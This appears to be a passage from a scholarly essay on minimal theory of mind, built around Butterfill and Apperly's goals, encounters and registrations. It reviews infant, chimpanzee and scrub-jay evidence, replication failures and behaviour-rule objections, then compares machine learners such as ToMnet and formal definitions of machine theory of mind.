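Some researchers distinguish theory of mind abilities from theory of mind cognition. An ability counts as a theory of mind ability if a creature has it partly because exploiting facts about others' mental states benefits the creature. A thief who steals only when nobody's eyes are in view has such an ability, even if the thief doesn't know what seeing is. Theory of mind cognition requires representing mental states. Labash and colleagues' agents, which avoided food that a dominant agent could see, clearly have a theory of mind ability, since training rewarded them for it.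 Their behaviour doesn't show whether they also represent mental states.

### Goals, encounters and registrations

The construction starts with an observer that represents only movements, and adds four principles.

The observer first learns to group movements by their goals. A goal here is an outcome, not an intention. For example, getting food is the goal of reaching if reaching has brought food in the past and happens now partly because it did. An observer can represent such a goal without representing any mental state.

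It then needs a way to track what others perceive. An agent's field is the set of objects that are close enough, well enough lit and not behind a barrier, and the agent "encounters" whatever is in its field. The principle is that an agent cannot pursue a goal involving an object it has never encountered. This is not strictly true, but it holds often enough to be useful. Scrub-jays, for example, prefer to hide food in distant, dark or concealed places when a competitor is watching. They could do this by representing what the competitor encounters, without any concept of seeing.

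Objects move, so the observer also has to represent where an agent last encountered each one. Butterfill and Apperly call this registration. In symbols, the place where agent $a$ registers object $o$ at time $t$ is

$$\text{reg}_t(a,o) = \text{place}_s(o),$$

where $s$ is the latest time, up to $t$, at which $o$ was in $a$'s field. A registration is correct if the object is still there. The principle is that an agent can succeed in acting on a particular object only if it registers the object correctly.

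In an experiment by Hare, Call and Tomasello, a subordinate chimpanzee watched someone hide food while a dominant competitor saw everything, saw nothing, or saw the food being hidden but not moved later to another place. Subordinates went for the food more often when the dominant had seen nothing than when it had seen everything, which encountering alone could explain. They also went for it more often when the dominant had missed only the move. The dominant had encountered the food in that case, so explaining the result requires registration, or something like it.

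So far the observer can predict only that a misinformed agent will fail. The last principle is that registration causes action, so an agent acts as if the object were where the agent registers it. The observer can now predict where a misinformed agent will look. In a study by Onishi and Baillargeon, an adult saw a piece of melon go into one box and was away when it moved to another. The researchers inferred from looking times that infants in their second year expected the adult to reach into the first box. An observer that represents registrations would expect the same, so it could pass a test that psychologists often treat as decisive evidence of a theory of mind.

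Whether this is a theory of mind depends partly on the definition. If a theory of mind must represent other representations, the construction fails, because goals, encounters and registrations are not representations. It qualifies under a weaker definition, which requires only a variable that lies between what happens to an agent and what the agent does, and that plays some of the roles of a mental state. But Butterfill and Apperly say the construction meets this weaker definition only once registration causes action, so attributing a goal is not enough.

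Moll, Ni and Stekeler-Weithofer (2022), in *Ontogenetic steps of understanding beliefs*, find registration "opaque", because it is supposed to be neither a spatial relation between an agent and an object nor a representation of the object. The formula above answers part of this objection by relating an agent to a place where it once encountered something, since such a relation can go out of date without representing anything. But it is hard to see how a past encounter could cause a present action unless the agent keeps some trace of it, and that trace looks much like a representation. This difficulty matters more for registration as an account of minds than for an observer that only has to make good predictions.

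### Mistakes about identity

An observer that represents registrations but not beliefs should fail to understand mistakes about identity. Suppose Mitch believes that Charly is in Baltimore, and Charly is Samantha. Mitch may not believe that Samantha is in Baltimore, since he may not know that they are the same person. But if he *registers* Charly in Baltimore, he also registers Samantha there, just as anyone standing to the left of Charly is standing to the left of Samantha. An observer that tracks only registrations should therefore be unable to understand why Mitch keeps looking for Samantha elsewhere.

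Butterfill and Apperly designed a test of whether children can attribute mistakes about identity, using a puppet that looks like a different person from each side. A child sees the puppet turn and learns that it has two sides. An adult across the table sees one side first and the other later, so has reason to think there are two puppets. When the puppet leaves, the adult reaches behind a screen for the "other" one. A child who can attribute this mistake to the adult should not be surprised by the reach.

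Scott and Baillargeon (2009), in *Which Penguin Is This?*, had already reported that 18-month-olds attribute false beliefs about identity. They used two toy penguins that looked the same when whole, but one came apart into two pieces. Infants seemed to expect an adult to mistake the assembled two-piece penguin for the one-piece penguin, and so to look for the two-piece penguin under a cover. Butterfill and Apperly reply that this expectation requires only reasoning about kinds of object. The adult could think, "This is a one-piece penguin, and there is always a two-piece penguin as well, so one must be under the cover," which involves no mistake about whether two things are one and the same.

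Several later results fit the predicted limit. *Attributing False Beliefs About Object Identity Reveals a Signature Blind Spot* reports that the automatic eye movements of three-year-olds, four-year-olds and adults did not take account of an actor's false belief about an object's identity. In *Are there signature limits in early theory of mind?*, Fizke, Butterfill and colleagues found that two- and three-year-olds helping somebody took account of that person's false belief about where an object was, but not of one that depended on how the person thought of the object. Explicit questions produce a different pattern. In *Children exhibit different performance patterns in explicit and implicit theory of mind*, Oktay-Gür, Schulz and Rakoczy (2018) gave 84 children aged three to six closely matched tasks with and without this second kind of belief, and the children did equally well on both.

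The adults' eye movements are the most informative of these results. Toddlers might fail an identity task only because it has more steps to follow. Adults know that people make mistakes about identity, so if their gaze doesn't reflect such mistakes, it probably depends on a faster and more limited process than their considered judgement, as Butterfill and Apperly expected. But an identity scene may be harder to process quickly for reasons unrelated to registration.

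The evidence on toddlers is disputed. *Are human toddlers unable to understand the aspectuality of a puppet's belief* discusses a study in which an adult asks for "the sefo". Some had taken the study to show that toddlers understand false beliefs about identity, but Gergely Csibra, who co-wrote it, argued that it supports only an understanding of false beliefs about location. Grazzani (2026), the first close adaptation of Butterfill and Apperly's test, still describes a lack of consensus on whether young children understand false beliefs about identity.

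### How secure the infant evidence is

Several of the infant studies that motivated the construction have not held up well.

Southgate, Senju and Csibra reported in 2007 that two-year-olds look in advance to where somebody with a false belief will search. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, repeated the study with 160 toddlers, using the original stimuli and working with two of the original researchers. They found no evidence that the toddlers anticipated the action. This undermines a result that many researchers had relied on, but it doesn't show that toddlers cannot track false beliefs, because a task that doesn't get children to predict an action cannot test what they base their predictions on.

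Other attempts were not much more successful. *Is Implicit Theory of Mind a Real and Robust Phenomenon?* reports attempts to replicate four influential tasks of this kind, only one of which replicated reliably. Kaltefleiter, Schuwerk and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence for goal- and mixed evidence for false belief-based action prediction*, followed children from age two to four and found evidence that they predict actions from goals, but mixed evidence that they predict them from false beliefs. The results for helping are mixed too. In a study by Buttelmann and others, an adult struggled to open a box after the toy inside had been moved elsewhere. Eighteen-month-olds tended to fetch the toy if the adult had not seen it moved, and to help open the box if the adult had. Moll and colleagues list two partial replications of this study and one failure.

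Children may learn to represent encounters before registrations. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2018) failed to reproduce an earlier result with 18-month-olds, who seemed to have no clear expectation about what someone with a false belief would do. They suggest that infants this age may track whether others know something without consistently representing what they wrongly believe. However, a large collaboration by Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025), *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, found no clear sign of this simpler ability in toddlers either. It tested 703 adults and 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months. The adults' anticipatory looks differed depending on whether an agent knew where something was. The toddlers' looks did not differ as predicted, although toddlers in pilot studies had anticipated actions from goals.

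Poulin-Dubois and Rakoczy (2018) called it an open question whether infants have a rich theory of mind, and later results have not settled it. The evidence is strongest for goals and weakest for false beliefs. Butterfill and Apperly describe what a creature *could* represent and don't claim that infants do so, so these results don't refute their account. But the infant evidence gives little reason to think that a learner that has recognised another agent's goal will soon come to represent what that agent registers.

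### Explaining it all with rules about behaviour

Povinelli and Vonk, who set out the behavioural abstraction hypothesis in *Chimpanzee minds*, have a more general objection. A chimpanzee that works out that a rival can see the food must do so from something observable, such as which way the rival is facing. A rule that leads directly from where the rival is facing to what it will do next makes the same prediction, so the idea of seeing adds nothing.

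In one experiment, for example, scrub-jays hid some food in front of one competitor and some in front of another. When they could later get to the food while the first competitor watched, they moved only the food that this competitor had seen them hide. Clayton and colleagues concluded that the jays attribute knowledge to their competitors. Penn and colleagues replied that a jay could simply follow a rule to move any food it had hidden when this competitor was present.

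The same argument applies to the two doors. Suppose the reward sometimes switches doors before the learner chooses, with a thud the learner can hear. Sometimes a shutter first blocks the TEACHER's view, with an audible click. After a click and then a thud, a learner that represents registrations should expect the light to be over the wrong door and choose the other one. But a learner with a table could add a row for "click, then thud" and soon find that the unlit door has the reward. The two learners would differ only in the first few such rounds, before the table has enough data for that row.

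There are several replies, and none settles the matter alone.

If six different signs indicate that an agent has encountered something, and this affects five kinds of action, an observer needs 30 separate rules to connect them. With a single variable in between, the observer needs only 11 connections, six leading in and five leading out. Andrew Whiten proposed "intervening variables" of this kind as a mark of simple mindreading. Eva and colleagues' agent gained the same advantage when it used nine clips to predict 162 outcomes. A sceptic can answer that the variable might stand for "has had an unobstructed line to the food", which is still a fact about bodies and places. This is a fair objection to the claim that chimpanzees understand seeing, but it is weaker against Butterfill and Apperly, because their notion of encountering is already very close to an unobstructed line.

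Butterfill and Apperly concede that an observer who knew enough could predict everything from behaviour alone, so they look for evidence other than successful prediction. One option is to ask subjects *why* somebody searched in the wrong place, but this requires language. Another is to test for interference. Adults count the dots in a picture more slowly when a figure in the picture sees a different number of them, even though the figure is irrelevant to the task. It is hard to see why a rule about the figure's behaviour would affect a person's own counting.

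*Submentalizing* (Heyes, 2014) proposes that general processes such as attention and memory can produce results that look like mindreading, without any mindreading or rules about behaviour. The figure in the picture may just draw attention to the dots on the side it faces, as an arrow would. According to *Beyond avatars and arrows* (Westra, 2021), few researchers doubt that people represent mental states when they say what somebody with a false belief will do, but researchers disagree about whether people also do so in the fast, unconscious cases.

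Butterfill and Apperly's most persuasive evidence comes from another experiment with jays. Emery and Clayton let jays hide food either in private or in front of an observer. Birds that had stolen food in the past later moved what the observer had seen them hide and left the rest, while birds that had never stolen moved little food. The observer behaved the same way with both groups, so a rule based only on its behaviour does not explain the difference. The thieves seem to have used their own experience to anticipate what another bird might do. A sceptic could still suppose that stealing taught them something more general, such as that hidden food tends to disappear.

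Heyes and Povinelli have both favoured tests that use the subject's own experience. The subject tries on two visors that look alike apart from their colour, and finds that it can see through only one. It has not seen others behave differently with the two visors, so if it then expects another individual to see through only that one, it has probably generalised from itself. The learner at the doors could face such a test only if something that blocked its own perceptions could also block the TEACHER's.

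### Which principles the learners meet

None of the learners described so far meets all four principles:

| Learner | Goals | Encountering | Correct registration needed for success | Registration causes action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butko and Movellan's robot, which detects contingencies | no | no | no | no |
| Orseau and colleagues' observer, which compares agents with devices | yes | no | no | no |
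| Shafto and colleagues' learner, which reasons about teaching | yes | no | no | no |
| Agents trained by reward to follow or avoid others | possibly | in behaviour only | no | no |

The robot represents only that sounds are more or less common after it vocalises, not any outcome the sounds are meant to bring about.

Orseau and colleagues' observer represents goals, but it computes the best route to each balloon from the actual layout of the maze. Suppose somebody moved a balloon while the triangle could not see it, and the triangle went to the old place. The observer would have to infer that the triangle was making errors or had a different goal, because it cannot represent the triangle's information as out of date.

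The learner in the teaching model reasons about a teacher who reasons about what the learner will conclude, which is more than minimal theory of mind requires. But the model assumes that the teacher always knows the right concept, so the learner cannot represent a teacher who is ignorant or has a false belief. A teacher who had misunderstood the concept would thoroughly mislead the learner.

Among the reward-trained agents, Labash and colleagues' came closest to tracking encountering, because their success depended on what was in the dominant's field of view. But the task never required them to keep track of what the dominant had seen earlier. Bhoopchand and colleagues' agent copied even wrong routes, so it would presumably also follow an expert to a place where a goal used to be, even if the agent itself had seen the goal move.

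A learner can infer that an unseen teacher exists without having a minimal theory of mind. It can conclude that the teacher wants it to choose the rewarded door without representing what the teacher has perceived. It can treat the teacher as something that tends to bring about a certain result, and the teacher's wrong lights as random errors.

A TEACHER that reacts to errors comes closer, because it must have some information about them. But a learner can predict the TEACHER's light without attributing a record of the learner's errors to the TEACHER. It only has to learn that the light usually comes on after an error. Attributing a record becomes useful only when the record can be wrong and affects more than one thing. Attributing such a record extends registration from the places of objects to other facts, which Butterfill and Apperly allow.

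Suppose the source can both turn on the light and make a sound after an error, and does each of them 90% of the time. If these are two separate reactions to the error, the learner gets both in 81% of the rounds after an error and neither in 1%. Now suppose instead that the source records whether the learner made an error, gets this right 90% of the time, and always acts on its record. The learner then gets both in 90% of those rounds and neither in 10%. If nine of ten such rounds bring both signals and one brings neither, the likelihood ratio in favour of a record is

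$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.81}\right)^{9} \times \frac{0.1}{0.01} \approx 26.$$

The record explains why the light and the sound fail together, much as mass explained both the scale reading and the collision in Eva and colleagues' experiments. A learner that inferred the record would represent something that can be wrong and that affects what the source does. But a relay with a switch that sometimes sticks could produce the same pattern, so inferring the record is not enough to infer an agent. The learner would have a minimal theory of mind only if it combined the record with a goal and so expected the source to do whatever would help a learner that had made the recorded choice.

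The ideal learners with reflective oracles may go beyond the minimal theory without having any of its concepts. Their hypotheses can include a second agent, represented as a policy that acts on that agent's own history of perceptions. If two sides of a puppet look different, the history contains two different perceptions, and the agent may search for a second puppet. The learner could therefore predict mistakes about identity, which an observer limited to registrations cannot do.

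### Machines built to model agents

*Machine Theory of Mind* (2018) shows what a network can predict about an agent when it is given the agent's location. The network, called ToMnet, observed other artificial agents moving around small grids. One part summarised an agent's past behaviour, another summarised its current behaviour, and a third used both summaries to predict what it would do next.

In a version of the Sally-Anne test, an agent saw an object it wanted but had to visit another square first. When it got there, the objects on the grid sometimes swapped places. An agent that could see the swap became much less likely to turn back, while an agent too far away to see it returned to where the object had been. ToMnet saw the whole grid, but it still predicted that the agent would go back after a swap the agent couldn't see. It made similar predictions even when its training included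 no swaps. However, it expected distant swaps to have some effect on the agent, so it had learned only roughly how far the agent could see.

In Butterfill and Apperly's terms, ToMnet's predictions match the principle that registration causes action. Its designers didn't program this principle into it, but they gave it each agent's movements as a separate record, and it neither acted nor received rewards in the world it observed. It needed further training on beliefs that the agents themselves reported before it could output beliefs directly. The designers left telling animate from inanimate things to future work, but the learner at the doors has to do this first.

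A formal definition from June 2026 also takes the agent as given. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, defines machine theory of mind as the problem of learning a function

$$f: \mathcal{A} \times \mathcal{E} \to \mathcal{M}, \qquad \text{where each model } m \in \mathcal{M} \text{ is a function } m: \mathcal{E} \to \mathcal{O}.$$

$\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible agents, $\mathcal{E}$ the set of possible environments and $\mathcal{O}$ the set of possible "insights" about an agent, such as its intention, its emotional state or its next decision. The function $f$ takes an agent in an environment and produces a model of that agent, and the model produces the insights. A second version lets $f$ depend on a class of agents, so that an observer can start with a stereotype and refine it while getting to know an individual.

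The agent is an input in both versions. The learner at the doors has no agent to put into $f$, so by this definition it does not yet face the problem of theory of mind. Once it has an agent, the definition is easy to meet, because an insight can be just the agent's most likely next decision. A table that predicts the lights could therefore count as a model of the TEACHER.

Cuzzolin's eight principles for a machine theory of mind are much more demanding. Different learners come closest to different ones:

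| What a machine theory of mind should do | Which learner comes closest |
|---|---|
| keep updating with experience | any that uses Bayes' rule |
| start by simulating itself | Meulemans and colleagues' embedded learner |
| learn from both watching and interacting | Ndousse and colleagues' novices |
| combine simulation with testing hypotheses | Orseau and colleagues' observer, in part |
| look for evidence to resolve ambiguity | Butko and Movellan's robot |
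| reason about others' reasoning | Shafto and colleagues' learner |
| produce several kinds of insight | ToMnet |
| represent its uncertainty | Butko and Movellan's robot, among others |

No single learner satisfies every principle on the list. Cuzzolin considers reinforcement learning well suited to continual updating and partly suited to learning from interaction, but thinks it fails to start from a simulation of the learner itself, because it is directed only outwards. The robot's place in the table also shows that these principles alone do not identify theory of mind. The robot actively looks for evidence and tracks its uncertainty, but it attributes only a rate of response to the other agent.

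### Whether thought comes first

All these accounts assume that a learner can have thoughts on its own before it attributes thoughts to others. The philosopher Donald Davidson denied this, holding that a creature has thoughts only if it interacts with another creature.

Davidson's argument concerns what thoughts are about. Suppose a creature responds in the same way whenever a lamp comes on. It could be responding to the lamp, to the light travelling from it or to the activity in its own eyes, since all of these occur every time, and its behaviour doesn't show which. If a second creature also responds to the lamp, and the two respond to each other's responses, they share a cause, located where the lines from the two creatures meet. Davidson called this triangulation. He also held that nobody can have a belief without grasping that it could be false, and that this idea of objective truth comes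 from communication.

If this is right, a solitary learner cannot first form the belief that another agent might exist and then collect evidence for it, because it would have no beliefs until it was already dealing with another agent. This affects only attribution, since the learner could still be sensitive to another agent and track it without having beliefs in Davidson's sense.

The TEACHER and the learner form a triangle, since both respond to the door that gives the reward and each responds to the other. Davidson's conditions might therefore begin to hold during the interaction that provides the evidence, although he thought full-blown belief also required language. One objection is that the learner can already be wrong on its own, for example when it expects a reward and does not receive one. Davidson could reply that the learner's expectation can fail without the learner understanding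 that it was wrong. A more serious problem is that two creatures' responses can have several causes in common. Both may respond to the lamp but also to the power supply behind it, and it is not obvious how adding a second creature decides between these causes.

Moll and colleagues defend a somewhat similar but milder view. They think children first understand beliefs practically, by responding to someone who is misinformed, and can judge what that person believes only at four or five. The toddlers who fetched the toy for the adult at the empty box would have this practical understanding. A learner that chose the unlit door whenever the TEACHER had missed a switch might have something similar, although Moll and colleagues tie this understanding to a uniquely human capacity for cooperation.

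### Selves, persons and other agents' rewards

The self also depends on others in the "Conscious Turing Machine", which the computer scientists Lenore and Manuel Blum describe in *AI Consciousness is Inevitable* (2024). It is a formal model of a machine in which many processors compete to broadcast information to all the others. At first, the machine's model of the world contains a single blob that stands for both the machine and everything else.

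When the infant machine runs low on fuel, it cries, and a fuel source (its mother) responds. The machine soon discovers that it and the fuel source are separate, and splits the blob that represented both into a sketch of itself and a sketch of the source. Blum and Blum write that its first sense of self arose when it found "that it was not the only entity in the world". Later it learns which parts belong to it by deciding to move them and checking whether they move.

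This story closely resembles the learner's problem, but Blum and Blum do not explain the difficult step, which is how the machine discovers that the fuel source is separate. Crying brings fuel and deciding to move a leg moves the leg, so both results depend on what the machine does. The machine might tell them apart by how reliably each result follows, as Watson suggested infants do to distinguish other people from their own reflections. Even then, it would have found only something that is not itself, since an automatic feeder that responded to crying would lead the machine to split the blob just as well as a mother would.

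*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) proposes theory of mind as one of three necessary conditions for an AI system to be a person, along with agency and self-awareness. The condition requires higher-order states, such as beliefs about another's beliefs, and the ability to use them to communicate in language. Ward draws on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of meaning, in which a speaker intends the audience to recognise the speaker's intention to get a response from them.

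An observer limited to registrations would not meet this condition, because registrations are not beliefs. Shafto and colleagues' learner comes closer, since it interprets each example based on what the teacher expects it to conclude, but it has no language. Ward judges such states by whether attributing them to a system is useful, so the condition has no sharp boundary. The conditions are also necessary but not sufficient, so a learner that inferred that a teacher exists and represented the teacher's beliefs would not thereby become a person.

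Stuart Armstrong's essay *mAIry's room* imagines two agents, each a computable version of AIXI, that receive the same observations, including both agents' rewards. Each agent tries to maximise only its own reward. It may find the other's reward informative, but it would give up all knowledge of that reward to increase its own total by the tiniest amount.

The difference also appears in simpler learners. When an agent that uses temporal difference learning receives an unexpectedly high reward, it immediately revises its estimates for all the situations that led there. When the other agent's reward is unexpectedly high, the learner is only in a slightly different situation, which matters only if it predicts something about the learner's own rewards. The essay suggests that the agent "experiences" its own reward in a way it does not experience the other's, but does not call this a conscious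 feeling.

These agents can see each other's rewards and do not have to infer them, yet each remains indifferent to the other's. Similarly, a learner at the doors could form an accurate model of what its teacher wants, perceives and registers, and still care whether the teacher gets what it wants only when that affects the learner's own payoffs.
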